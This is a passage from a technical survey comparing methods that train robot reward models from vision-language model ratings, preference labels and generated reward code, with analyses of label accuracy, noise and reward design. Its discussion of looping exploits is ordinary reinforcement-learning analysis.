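*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds two practical objections to comparisons. Showing the VLM two items roughly doubles what it has to process, and when both are about equally good or bad, it often invents a difference. Letting the VLM abstain reduces the invented differences but wastes the query. The paper's method, ERL-VLM, shows the VLM one item and asks it to choose a rating from a short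 list such as "bad", "average" and "good". With three levels, an answer can carry up to 1.6 bits, and "good" marks the task as done.

Training a reward model on these ratings takes more work than it might seem. The model adds up its rewards over the clip (or takes the single reward, for a still image) and rescales the total to a number R between 0 and 1. Boundaries divide that range into one section per rating. For a rating whose section runs from a to b, the predicted probability is proportional to

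exp(−(R − a)(R − b))

The product is negative only when R lies between a and b, so the section that contains R gets the highest probability. The method recomputes the boundaries for each batch of training examples so that each section holds about as many items as the VLM gave the corresponding rating.

Early in training, almost every rating is "bad". A batch with only "bad" ratings can't show the reward model where the boundaries between ratings should go, so the model learns to predict "bad" for everything, much as the score model learned to predict zero. Luu and colleagues prevented this by including examples of every rating in each batch and giving rare ratings more weight. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the absolute error, which reduces the effect of wrong labels. Both changes helped, the new loss most. Wang and colleagues' score model used neither, so some of its failure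 may have come from how they trained it rather than from the scores.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the VLM and the same number of queries for each method, ERL-VLM did best on six of seven tasks, averaged over three runs. Three of the tasks came from Meta-World:

| Task | Ratings that were right about success or failure | Best number of levels | Policy compared with RL-VLM-F's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 90% | 2 | Better |
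| Drawer Open | 65% | 3 | About the same |
| Soccer | 67% | Not tested | Better |

Luu and colleagues measured accuracy by having the VLM rate an expert's attempt ten times and checking its ratings, except "average" ones, against the benchmark's success test. Whether a drawer counts as open is a matter of degree, unlike whether a cube is in a hole. With only two rating levels, the VLM sometimes rated a successfully opened drawer "bad". Four levels did worse than fewer on both tasks where the researchers tried four.

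Finer ratings can therefore carry less information in practice, even though they can carry more in theory. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and equally prone to error, an answer that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, while one that is right 65% of the time carries only about 0.07. Accuracy matters far more than the number of options, and this is also true of comparisons.

The other four results came from ALFRED, a simulated household in which an agent has to pick up, put down, cool or clean objects. Here the reward learned from comparisons barely trained a policy. Luu and colleagues blame the small budget of 1,500 queries for 20 tasks, or 75 per task. But their rating prompt asked the VLM to rate every step in a clip, so one answer could contain a dozen ratings, while a comparison gave only one label. It also told the VLM to rate a step "average" if it was critical for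 reaching the goal, for example because the object came into view, and the comparison prompt had no such hint. The ALFRED results therefore favour the combination of ratings, per-step labels and the hint, and it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the ratings themselves.

The Meta-World results should also be read with caution. The budget of 10,000 queries was half what Wang and colleagues had allowed, and when Luu and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F on Soccer, it did worse than in the original paper, while CLIP and RoboCLIP did better than Wang and colleagues had reported. A test on a real robot arm, which learned to open a drawer from 50 human demonstrations, included ratings but no comparisons. The success rate was 60% with ratings, 37% with a reward only at the end of each demonstration, and 23% with plain imitation.

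Ratings seem better when queries are scarce and a person can say in advance what a good result looks like. Luu and colleagues recommend first having the VLM rate one successful attempt several times to see how many rating levels it can handle. This takes few queries, but a robot facing a new task may not have a successful attempt to rate.

### Reward programs written by a model

If a language model writes the reward as a program, no model has to look at pictures during training. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the goal, a Python description of the environment, and some useful mathematical functions. The description lists the objects and the quantities the program can read, such as positions. GPT-4 wrote a dense reward. The system then ran the program and returned any error messages so that GPT-4 could fix the code, which cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero.

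On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on expert-written rewards, or better. In Drawer Open, they succeeded more often than policies trained on the expert's reward. Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings to suit the experts' rewards, so the comparison should, if anything, favour the experts.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) added a search over reward programs. GPT-4 reads the parts of the simulator's code that define the state and writes 16 reward programs. The system trains a policy on each program that runs and measures how well the policy does the task. It then gives GPT-4 the best program and a record of how each term of its reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 more. Eureka runs five rounds and repeats the whole search five times from scratch, so it may train up to 400 policies for a single task.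 The final rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

The search depends on a fitness function, a measure of success that somebody has already written, which Eureka turns into a reward that is easier to learn from. Eureka also chooses its programs by the same measure that Ma and colleagues use to compare them with the experts' rewards, which gives it an advantage. Where no such measure existed, they had a person watch the policy and describe in words what to change. A simulated humanoid trained this way ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 users preferred how it ran.

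A reward program can use quantities that don't appear in a still image. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, and two still images wouldn't show which pen is turning faster. A person can also read the program and see what it rewards.

To move Text2Reward's policies to a real arm, Xie and colleagues had to estimate cubes' positions with a depth camera and a model that picks out objects in images. Wang and colleagues' objection that code can't handle objects with complicated shapes is only partly right, since Text2Reward could write programs for a chair when the simulator supplied a cloud of points on its surface.

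Neither Wang and colleagues nor Luu and colleagues compared their methods with generated code, because they assumed that the reward could use only images and a description of the goal. When a simulator provides the state, code is probably the better choice, because it measures progress exactly and needs no VLM queries during training. Comparisons are most useful when progress is visible in an image but hard to measure, and an untrained policy would almost never pass a success test. Folding a cloth in a real room fits that description well, although RL-VLM-F fell short on cloth.

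## How often are the labels wrong, and how do methods cope?

Researchers measure the accuracy of a VLM's labels by showing it pairs of pictures where they already know which is better and counting how often it picks that one. They determine the better picture from the benchmark's reward, or take both pictures from a successful attempt, in which the later one should be closer to the goal. The VLM can also abstain, and researchers count abstentions in different ways, so an accuracy of 60% can mean quite different things in different papers.

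### Similar pictures are the hard ones

Wang and colleagues sorted the image pairs from each task into ten groups by how much the two images differed in progress. The more they differed, the more often the VLM was right, and the less often it was wrong or abstained. The trend was clearest in CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer, and right labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task. They checked the labels against the benchmark's own reward, which on Sweep Into also gives credit for an unnecessary grasp, so some of the labels counted as wrong on that task may have been right.

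Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, put numbers on the same trend for five open VLMs from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL families. They took two frames from a single demonstration of a task and varied how far apart the frames were. Their prompt urged the VLM to be cautious. Accuracy here covers only the pairs that the VLM answered:

| Frames apart | Abstained (average) | Right when it answered (average) | Abstained (Drawer Open) | Right when it answered (Drawer Open) |
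|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 61.3% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 61.6% | 79.6% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 49.2% | 91.3% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 29.5% | 100% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 11.6% | 99.4% |

The averages cover four tasks in the first three rows but only two in the last, so the Drawer Open columns are better for comparing rows. At the smallest gap, 100 queries yield about 24 labels, roughly 15 right and 9 wrong. At the largest gap, they yield about 72 labels, nearly all of them right.

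Wu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 92.3%, but any overall figure depends on the mix of pairs. An untrained policy hardly moves anything, so early in training most pairs probably resemble the first row. Demonstrations are also easier to judge than a learner's attempts, because in a demonstration the ball moves steadily towards the goal, while a learner may knock it sideways or behind the net.

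*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) reports lower figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across ten simulated tasks, the model labelled 41.6% of image pairs correctly and 15.6% wrongly, and gave no preference on the other 42.8%. This means 27% of the preferences it gave were wrong.

### Ten models on the same pairs

Chen and colleagues compared eight VLMs that answer in words with CLIP and MineCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on videos of the game Minecraft. For each of ten tasks they prepared 100 pairs. In 50 of them the second picture was better, and in the other 50 it was not, either because the first was better or because the two were indistinguishable. Some of the results:

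| Model | Pass Water | Soccer | Sweep Into | Drawer Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

Across the ten tasks, Gemini scored between 0.70 and 0.91, while many of the open models stayed close to 0.5. Gemma scored exactly 0.50 on seven tasks, probably not by guessing, since random guessing would get exactly 50 out of 100 right only about 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues counted "unsure" as "the second picture is not better", so a model that always abstains scores exactly 0.50, as does one that always chooses the first picture. RL-VLM-F would discard every label from the model that abstains but train on every label from the one that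 chooses the first picture.

CLIP's accuracy of 0.07 on Drawer Open is stranger, because it means that CLIP chose the wrong picture 93 times out of 100. Its labels still contain a lot of information about the drawer, since reversing them would make 93% of them correct.

The wording of the prompt matters about as much as the choice of model. Gemini's 0.70 on Pass Water and 0.87 on Soccer come from a prompt with three preliminary questions, like the one in RL-VLM-F. Gemini scored 0.58 and 0.73 with the single short question that Chen and colleagues used for training. The other eight published scores match the results from the short question. GPT-4.1-nano, by contrast, did better on Soccer with the short question (0.84) than with the longer prompt (0.60). With 100 pairs, a score of 0.8 has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so these differences are too large to be chance, but many of the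 smaller ones in the table could be.

Although 0.58 is barely above chance, policies trained with that prompt solved Pass Water in every test episode at their best checkpoint. The scoring rule may explain this. A VLM that abstained on 84 of the 100 pairs, 42 of each kind, and got the other 16 right would also score 0.58 without making a wrong choice. Chen and colleagues don't report how often Gemini abstained, so its real error rate on Pass Water could be from negligible to about 42%.

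More accurate labels seem to give better policies. Chen and colleagues trained policies separately on labels from Gemini, Phi-3.5 and MiniCPM, and the policies' performance broadly matched the order of the models' accuracy.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the papers on RL-VLM-F, VARP, VLM-AR3L, SPEAR and CoRe give no label accuracy for a frontier model of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Ni and colleagues, who tried a newer labeller on Hammer, a task in which the arm has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. With a reward learned only from the VLM's labels, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the policy's success rate from 49.3% to 62.6%, at six times the cost. This gain doesn't directly measure label accuracy, because a policy's success depends on much besides the labels.

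### Position bias and mixed-up pictures

Wu and colleagues started with RL-VLM-F's prompt and found two faults in the VLM's answers. One was position bias, in which the VLM's choice depended on the order of the pictures, often favouring the second regardless of its content. The other was that the VLM attributed details of one picture to the other. For example, if it places the open drawer in the first picture when it was in the second, the label is reversed even though the VLM identified both drawers correctly.

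Randomising the order of the two pictures limits the damage from position bias. Suppose a VLM ignores the pictures in 20% of its answers and names the second one. On average, half of those answers will be right by luck, so the bias adds at most 10 percentage points of error. The harm would be much greater if the older picture always came first, because those answers would then always favour the newer picture, even when there had been no progress.

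To reduce the bias and the mixing, Wu and colleagues had the VLM analyse each picture separately before comparing them, and told it to abstain when in doubt. They report that this removed most of both faults, but give no figures for the old prompt. Describing the pictures separately loses part of the appeal of comparisons, because the VLM no longer sees both pictures when it decides what to mention about each.

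### Random errors and systematic errors

A reward model can learn the right order from labels that are often wrong, provided that the errors are random. Suppose picture B is better than picture A, and each time the VLM compares them it picks the wrong one with probability e. Let d be the reward gap r(B) − r(A), and let p be the Bradley-Terry probability of B, 1 / [1 + exp(−d)]. Over many labels, the average loss is

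average loss = −(1 − e) ln p − e ln(1 − p)

The slope of this loss with respect to d is p − (1 − e). While p is below 1 − e the slope is negative, so training widens the gap, and when p is above 1 − e training narrows it. It settles where p = 1 − e, which means

d = ln[(1 − e) / e]

| Error rate e | Fitted gap between the better and the worse picture |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 1.39 |
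| 30% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.41 |

Error rates below 50% shrink the reward gap between two pictures, but the better picture still gets the higher reward. If every gap shrank by the same factor, the ranking of policies by return wouldn't change. RL-VLM-F limits the difference between two rewards to 2, so error rates below about 12% all lead to the same gap.

Reward gaps can't all follow the formula, because they have to add up. For example, if the VLM compares a shut, a half-open and an open drawer and errs on 20% of the comparisons for each pair, the formula gives a gap of 1.39 between any two of them. This is impossible, since the gap from shut to open is the sum of the other two. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit still orders the drawers correctly, with gaps of about 0.97 between neighbours and 1.94 between the extremes.

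Random errors increase the number of labels needed. Being equally sure which of two pictures wins the majority takes 13 or 14 times as many labels at an error rate of 40% as at 20%. The reward model is rarely trained on the same pair twice, but errors on similar pairs average out in much the same way.

All this assumes that label errors are independent. Suppose instead that the VLM mistakes the shadow under a closed drawer for an opening. It may then mislabel 90% of the pairs that show this shadow, which gives a fitted gap of −2.20. Collecting more of these labels only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

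A VLM with an overall accuracy of 80% may be wrong one time in five on every kind of pair, or it may be right on four of five equally common kinds and always wrong on the fifth. The first pattern of errors would still produce a usable reward, but the second would produce one that is highest in the wrong place for some states, and policy training steers the policy toward such places. CLIP on Drawer Open is the extreme case, since a reward model fitted to its choices would reward the arm for keeping the drawer shut.

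The published accuracy figures don't distinguish between the two kinds of error. Most errors occur between similar pictures, which is mildly reassuring because a swapped label does little harm there. A direct test would be to query the model about the same pairs many times, in both orders, and check whether it repeats the same mistakes. None of the five papers reports results from such a test.

### Choosing pairs the model can answer

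When Wu and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F on Drawer Open, with pairs drawn at random, the VLM abstained on more than half of them. SPEAR, their own method, gives each candidate pair a score before it queries the VLM:

score = predicted chance that the VLM answers × expected information from the answer

The first factor comes from a small network that learns from the VLM's earlier replies. Its inputs are an overall comparison of the two pictures, made with the VLM's own image encoder, and a finer comparison of matching patches. The network keeps training throughout because the pictures change as the policy improves.

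The second factor measures how much the possible reward models disagree. It is the uncertainty of their average prediction minus the average of their separate uncertainties. If one model gives picture B a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty, while each model alone has 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the information expected from a reliable answer. If both models predict 50%, they agree, so the factor is zero for that pair of pictures.

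If the VLM has only a 30% chance of answering the first pair, that pair's score falls from 0.53 to 0.16. A pair with half as much information but an 80% chance of an answer scores higher, at 0.21. SPEAR then picks a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs so that it doesn't ask nearly the same question 40 times.

On Drawer Open, SPEAR without its warm-up reward needed 960 queries to reach a 30% success rate, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. The VLM abstained on 29.6% of SPEAR's pairs and 55.5% of RL-VLM-F's, which left 676 usable labels for SPEAR and about 730 for RL-VLM-F. Nearly all of the reduction in queries therefore came from avoiding abstentions, and very little from more instructive answers.

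The saving matters because each query to the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 model took about 30 seconds, even on Wu and colleagues' eight data-centre GPUs. Christiano and colleagues' contractors were at least six times as fast. Including the time to train the predictor, SPEAR reached 30% in 9.1 hours and RL-VLM-F in 13.6. Chen and colleagues timed most of their small VLMs at well under a second per query on a single consumer graphics card, but the accuracy of those models was often near 0.5.

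For a closer look at the selection rule, Wu and colleagues replaced the VLM with a program that abstains and errs about as often as their five models did. These are the success rates on Drawer Open at the end of training:

| How the pairs were chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 14.0% |
| By expected information alone | 21.0% |
| By chance of an answer alone | 69.7% |
| By both | 80.7% |

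Expected information alone is a poor basis for choosing which pictures to compare when the VLM can abstain, because the reward models are often unsure about the same pictures that the VLM finds hard to tell apart.

The program in this test makes mistakes at random, at a rate that depends only on how far apart the two states are in the benchmark's reward, so it produces only the tolerable kind of error. SPEAR's predictor learns to predict whether the VLM will answer, not whether the answer will be right. The two were correlated in the tests on demonstrations, but a VLM that is confidently wrong about some kind of picture would answer readily, and SPEAR would keep sending it such pairs. Other methods send doubtful pairs to a person.

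### Giving the labeller something to compare

Good selection can't help much when all the stored pictures look the same. The reward model can't supply a useful reward until it has been trained on varied pictures, but the policy won't produce those pictures until it has a reward to learn from.

SPEAR gets around this with a warm-up reward. The VLM writes a short reward program, as in Text2Reward, which may use only quantities that a real robot could measure, such as the distance between the gripper and the handle, and not the goal coordinates that a simulator supplies. The policy trains on this rough reward while the VLM labels pairs in the background, then switches to the learned reward once the warm-up return stops rising. The warm-up also rewards the gripper for approaching the handle, which a reward learned from pictures of the object alone does not do.

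After the switch, a random policy controls parts of some episodes, which keeps producing new situations. The chance of this is inversely proportional to the square root of the episode number, so it is a tenth as high in the hundredth episode as in the first.

With the simulated labeller again, Drawer Open succeeded 24.8% of the time with neither measure, 67.0% with the warm-up reward alone, 73.6% with the spells of random control alone, and 88.3% with both. The runs varied too much to rank the two measures, but random control raised the success rate about as much as the warm-up reward did, and it requires no queries or measurements.

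In the main comparison, Wu and colleagues used the real VLM for RL-VLM-F and SPEAR and ran every method five times. PEBBLE is included with labels from the benchmark's own reward, so its labels contain no mistakes by that standard. These are success rates over the last tenth of training:

| Task | Text2Reward | PEBBLE, benchmark's labels | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 34.8% | 10.0% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
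| Button Press | 53.7% | 41.2% | 17.9% | 67.0% |
| Soccer | 8.9% | 91.0% | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Window Open | 87.7% | 5.3% | 69.2% | 84.9% |
| Drawer Close | 95.8% | 88.1% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Door Close | 99.8% | 73.0% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Average | 63.4% | 51.4% | 65.1% | 88.9% |

SPEAR leads RL-VLM-F by 22.9 points halfway through training and by 23.8 at the end. The 23.3 points in the paper's abstract match neither figure. Drawer Open and Button Press account for about 70% of the final lead, while the two closing tasks had almost no room for improvement.

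The most surprising result is in the PEBBLE column, where labels without mistakes led to worse policies on average than InternVL3's labels did. The two differed in more than their labels, since PEBBLE chose its pairs by uncertainty and the benchmark's reward depends on more than the state of the object. Even so, wrong labels can't have been the main obstacle in these runs. Exploration and the choice of pairs seem to have mattered more.

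### Drawing the path on the picture

Some labels are wrong because the image lacks the information needed to compare two attempts. Both attempts may end with a drawer equally far open, one after a direct pull and the other after a long detour, and a VLM that sees only the last frame can't tell them apart.

*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the gripper's path onto the last frame. It records the gripper's position at every step, projects these positions into the camera's view, and connects them with a line that starts bright yellow and darkens toward the end. RL-VLM-F instead removes the robot from the image.

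On three Meta-World tasks, GPT-4o labelled attempts with nearly identical end states more accurately when the lines were drawn, with accuracy rising from 68% to 84%. By the formula above, that would more than double the fitted gap, from 0.75 to 1.66. The reference answers came from the reward for the whole attempt, which depends on the path, so the lines helped more by supplying missing evidence than by correcting misreadings. Drawing them requires a calibrated camera, and Singh and colleagues note that hidden movements and unusual viewpoints cause problems.

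VARP also changes how the reward model learns. Singh and colleagues worry that a reward fitted to old labels will stop suiting the policy as it improves, and they add a second term to the loss:

loss = preference loss − λ × average learned return of the current policy

The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. The paper explains this term as a guard against high rewards for unsuccessful behaviour. As printed, however, the term doesn't depend on success. It lowers the loss whenever the reward model gives a higher reward to what the policy is already doing, good or bad. If the policy had found a loophole, the term would raise the reward for it, and only the preference labels would counteract this.

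Singh and colleagues report that using the drawings and the extra term together raised success rates on the three tasks from below 50% to around 80%. They also report a 27% rise in episode reward, but they define episode reward as the sum of the learned reward. Each method learns its own reward, and VARP's extra term directly increases that sum, so the figure doesn't show how well the arm did the task. When they tested the extra term alone, a program labelled the pairs using the benchmark's true reward, so the gain from the term is unproven for labels containing a VLM's mistakes.

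### Short videos and a reward in two parts

CoRe shows the VLM short clips instead of single images. In the Meta-World tasks, each clip covers 20 steps, reduced to three frames, and the prompt adds pictures of the starting state and the finished task. Correct labels rose from 41.6% with single images to 51.5% with clips, while wrong labels hardly changed, from 15.6% to 15.0%, so the clips mainly turned abstentions into correct answers. Among the pairs that the VLM did answer, the error rate fell from 27% to 23%. Ni and colleagues credit the frame-by-frame comparison, though the picture of the finished task may also have helped. Someone has to supply that picture, whereas RL-VLM-F doesn't need one.

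A preference label shows which clip should have the higher total reward, but not which frames earned it. CoRe therefore also has the VLM rate how complete the task looks in each frame, turns the ratings into weights that add up to 1, and penalises the reward model for distributing its reward across the frames differently. The ratings are rough, with an average rank correlation with true progress of only 0.48 (a perfect ordering would score 1). Even so, adding the weights raised the learned reward's correlation with progress along expert attempts from 0.56 to 0.77, compared with 0.44 for RL-VLM-F.

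The policy receives this learned reward together with a reward from a program that GPT-4.1 mini writes and revises during training. For each revision, the language model writes four candidates, and CoRe keeps the one that agrees with the most VLM labels. This requires no extra training, whereas Eureka would train a policy on each candidate.

Noisy labels work well for choosing among four programs. Suppose 20% of 500 labels are wrong at random. A program that ranks every pair correctly will agree with about 80% of the labels, and one that ranks 70% of pairs correctly will agree with about 62%. Chance shifts each figure by only about two percentage points, so the better program is easy to identify. But if the VLM makes a systematic error, its labels will favor a program that makes the same error.

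CoRe's program and learned reward make up for each other's weaknesses. Averaged over seven Meta-World tasks, the program alone succeeded 83% of the time, the learned reward alone 59%, and the two together 99.0%, close to the 99.3% of the benchmark's hand-written reward. On Button Press, the program alone reached 59.3% and the learned reward alone 8.7%, but their sum reached 100%. With cloth, which is hard to describe in code, the learned reward did better than the program. CoRe used 500 labels per Meta-World task, while RL-VLM-F used 5,000.

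CoRe also had information that RL-VLM-F did not. Its programs read object positions from the simulator. Before training, CoRe picks its first program by how well each candidate completes the task, so it needs a measure of completion, and the language model sees task scores when it revises the program. The 99.0% shows how well noisy labels can work when they refine a reward that already has access to the state, which is easier than creating one from images and a phrase.

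### Three reruns of the same method

Chen, Ni and Wu and their colleagues each reran RL-VLM-F for comparison with their own methods, and on Drawer Open they got very different results:

| Rerun for comparison with | VLM | Pairs per 1,000 steps | When measured | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-AR3L | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | Best checkpoint, three runs | 100% |
| CoRe | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | End of training, three runs | 100% |
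| SPEAR | InternVL3-78B | 4 | Last tenth of training, five runs | 33.9% |

The choice of checkpoint explains some of this. A policy's best checkpoint shows that it could open the drawer at some point in training, even if it later lost the ability. But the policies in CoRe's comparison still succeeded every time at the end of training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The test conditions seem a likelier cause than InternVL3, since SPEAR reached 86.4% with the same VLM and the same number of queries, and PEBBLE reached only 10.0% with the benchmark's labels. The SPEAR comparison had the fewest labels per step. Chen and Ni and their colleagues also kept Wang and colleagues' easier starting position and camera view, while Wu and colleagues mention neither. A rerun under Wu and colleagues' conditions with Gemini as the labeller would show how much of the difference is due to the VLM.

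## Should the reward judge a state or the progress between states?

The reward models described so far score one moment at a time and add up the scores. More accurate labels can't help such a model if what the designer wants doesn't show in a single picture. In VLM-AR3L, Chen and colleagues therefore fit two reward models to the same labels. One scores the current picture, and the other estimates whether the agent has moved towards the goal since an earlier picture.

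### Two reward models from one set of labels

The score is an absolute reward, which depends only on the current observation s(t):

absolute reward = r(s(t))

The reward model in RL-VLM-F scores each picture separately, while the relative reward comes from a network that takes two pictures. A shared image encoder turns each picture into 128 numbers, and two further layers combine all 256 numbers to estimate F(x, y), the probability that picture x is better than picture y. The network is trained on the same preference labels with the same cross-entropy loss as RL-VLM-F, but it doesn't have to calculate this probability from two separate scores.

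Successive frames look almost alike, so during policy training the network compares the current picture with the one from 16 steps earlier. It does this in both orders:

p⁺ = F(current, earlier)
p⁻ = F(earlier, current)

| Condition | Relative reward |
|---|---|
| p⁺ above 0.52 and p⁻ below 0.48 | +1 |
| p⁻ above 0.52 and p⁺ below 0.48 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, a threshold of 0.52 corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.08, so a barely visible improvement earns the same +1 as a large one.

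The check in both orders matters more than the threshold suggests because of how Chen and colleagues label pairs on which the VLM abstains. RL-VLM-F discards these pairs, but Chen and colleagues keep them for the two-picture network and give them the same label as pairs in which the first picture is better. Taken literally, this trains the network to prefer whichever of two similar pictures comes first, so p⁺ and p⁻ both come out high. If only p⁺ counted, an idle arm could earn +1 at every step. Requiring the two orders to agree makes that reward 0. When Chen and colleagues removed the check, performance dropped notably across tasks.

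The policy receives a weighted sum of the two rewards, scaled to the same range:

reward = α × absolute reward + (1 − α) × relative reward

With α = 0.5, the value used throughout, an agent in a state that scores 0.4 receives a reward of 0.7 if it has just made progress, 0.2 if nothing has changed and −0.3 if it has moved away from the goal.

Chen and colleagues added the relative reward partly because state scores drift during training. They took the reward models from two points in one training run, after 512,000 and 942,000 steps, and applied both to the same expert demonstration. The state scores differed a lot, while the running total of the relative rewards was more consistent. The comparison covers only one demonstration, and some of the difference comes from how the rewards are defined, since state scores can all shift up or down together without changing any predicted preference,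 while a reward with three possible values can't be rescaled.

### A task that goes round in a ring

Suppose an agent has to keep moving clockwise through four positions, A, B, C and D, and then back to A. Every clockwise move is progress, so a labeller who makes no mistakes prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D. State scores that agreed with all four labels would have to satisfy

r(A) < r(B) < r(C) < r(D) < r(A)

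which is impossible, because r(A) can't be less than itself. Collecting more labels changes nothing. If the four comparisons are equally common, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all four scores are equal, so perfect labels produce a reward that is the same everywhere.

It doesn't help to pay for the improvement in the score instead of the score itself. Whatever the four scores are, the improvements over one lap add up to

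[r(B) − r(A)] + [r(C) − r(B)] + [r(D) − r(C)] + [r(A) − r(D)] = 0

A network that takes two pictures has no such constraint. It can rate the later picture higher in all four comparisons and give a reward of +1 for each move, so a lap totals +4 and a lap in the wrong direction totals −4.

Chen and colleagues built this task, called it RingWorld, and trained agents on it with each kind of reward. The agents trained with the relative reward learned to go round, and those trained with the absolute reward did not. They report learning curves but no success rates, and the result mostly confirms what already follows from the algebra.

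The impossibility also depends on what counts as a state. If the observation included the agent's velocity, a state score could simply be higher for clockwise motion. With still images, the information about motion has to come from the second picture. Stirring a pot and turning a crank have the same structure as the ring, but none of the ten tasks in Chen and colleagues' main evaluation does. Nine end in a result, such as an open drawer or a bucket of milk, and the tenth is to hold a pole upright. RingWorld therefore shows that a relative reward can express tasks that scores for still images can't, but it doesn't explain why the relative reward should help on tasks without that structure.

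### The constant that comparisons leave open

State scores have another weakness, even when the states have a consistent order. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged, but in a task that ends on completion, it can change whether the best policy ever completes the task.

Suppose the reward model gives 0.6 to a picture of a nearly finished task and 0.9 to a picture of a finished one, and the episode ends when the task is done. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that hovers just short of the goal forever collects

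0.6 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 60

A policy that finishes at once collects 0.9. Now subtract 1 from every reward:

| Rewards for "nearly finished" and "finished" | Return from hovering | Return from finishing at once | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 60 | 0.9 | Hover |
| −0.4 and −0.1 | −40 | −0.1 | Finish |

Both versions of the reward fit the labels equally well. Keeping the rewards between −1 and 1 limits the constant but does not determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists such ambiguities for different sources of data about a reward, so a designer can check whether they matter for the task.

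Meta-World's fixed 500-step episodes hide the problem, because a policy that finishes early keeps collecting 0.9 per step. Finishing at once then gives a discounted return of 89.4, compared with 59.6 for hovering. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers both returns by 99.3, so finishing still ranks higher. The problem could still occur when a robot is trained to stop once the job is done.

A relative reward gives nothing for standing still, which removes the incentive to hover. VLM-AR3L restores part of that incentive by adding half of the state score to the relative reward. Hovering at a state score of 0.6 per step would be worth 30 under the combined reward in an endless episode.

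### Collecting reward from a loop

A reward function that can credit an agent for every lap of a ring can also credit it for unwanted laps. The example below is derived from VLM-AR3L's formulas, with made-up distances. Chen and colleagues don't report any policy that behaves this way.

Suppose an arm has to push an object to a target 16 cm away, and the two-picture network detects a change only if the object has moved more than 2 cm in 16 steps. The policy pushes the object to the target at 1 cm per step, which takes 16 steps, then drags it back at 0.1 cm per step, which takes 160. During the retreat the object moves only 1.6 cm in 16 steps, so the network never detects the movement and never gives −1. The network does detect the approach, and because the 16-step comparisons overlap, it gives +1 about 25 times. After 176 steps the object is back where it started, and the policy has gained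 a total reward of about 25.

A policy that loops can approach the target three times in a 500-step episode, earning a total reward of 76. A policy that pushes the object to the target once and leaves it there earns 27. Discounting makes the later approaches worth much less, but with a discount factor of 0.99, looping still earns slightly more.

The absolute half of the reward counteracts this. Suppose the state score rises evenly from 0.2 at the start to 0.8 at the target, both halves are weighted at 0.5, and there is no discounting. Over the episode, leaving the object at the target then earns about 70 more in state scores than looping does, while looping earns about 25 more in relative reward. This is a better argument for combining the two rewards than the ring is, but it works only if the state score is highest at the target.

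Long before learned rewards, Randløv and Alstrøm saw something very similar when they trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

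The hand-written rewards that Chen and colleagues use for comparison on three Minecraft tasks have the same asymmetry. They give the agent 0.1 for each unit it gets closer to the animal and deduct nothing when it moves away. If the formula uses the current distance, the agent can collect the reward repeatedly by stepping back and approaching again. If it uses the closest distance so far, the agent earns reward only when it gets closer than it has been before. The paper's definition does not make clear which distance the formula uses.

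### What the combined reward gained

Chen and colleagues tested VLM-AR3L on ten tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the labeller. VLM-AR3L succeeded every time on six of them (CartPole, Straighten Rope, Pass Water and three from Meta-World), but so did RL-VLM-F and policies trained on the benchmark's own rewards, which means these six can't show whether the relative reward helps.

The differences all come from MineDojo, a benchmark built on the game Minecraft. The agent has to fight a spider, milk a cow, shear a sheep or hunt a cow. It starts with the right tool in hand and the animal nearby. Unlike the policies for the other six tasks, which read exact measurements from the simulator, these policies receive only the first-person camera view. The table gives success rates at the best checkpoint of each run, averaged over three runs:

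| Task | Hand-written dense reward | Reward for success only | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat Spider | 99% ± 4 | 84% ± 10 | 53% ± 36 | 85% ± 5 |
| Milk Cow | 38% ± 15 | 37% ± 1 | 50% ± 32 | 95% ± 0 |
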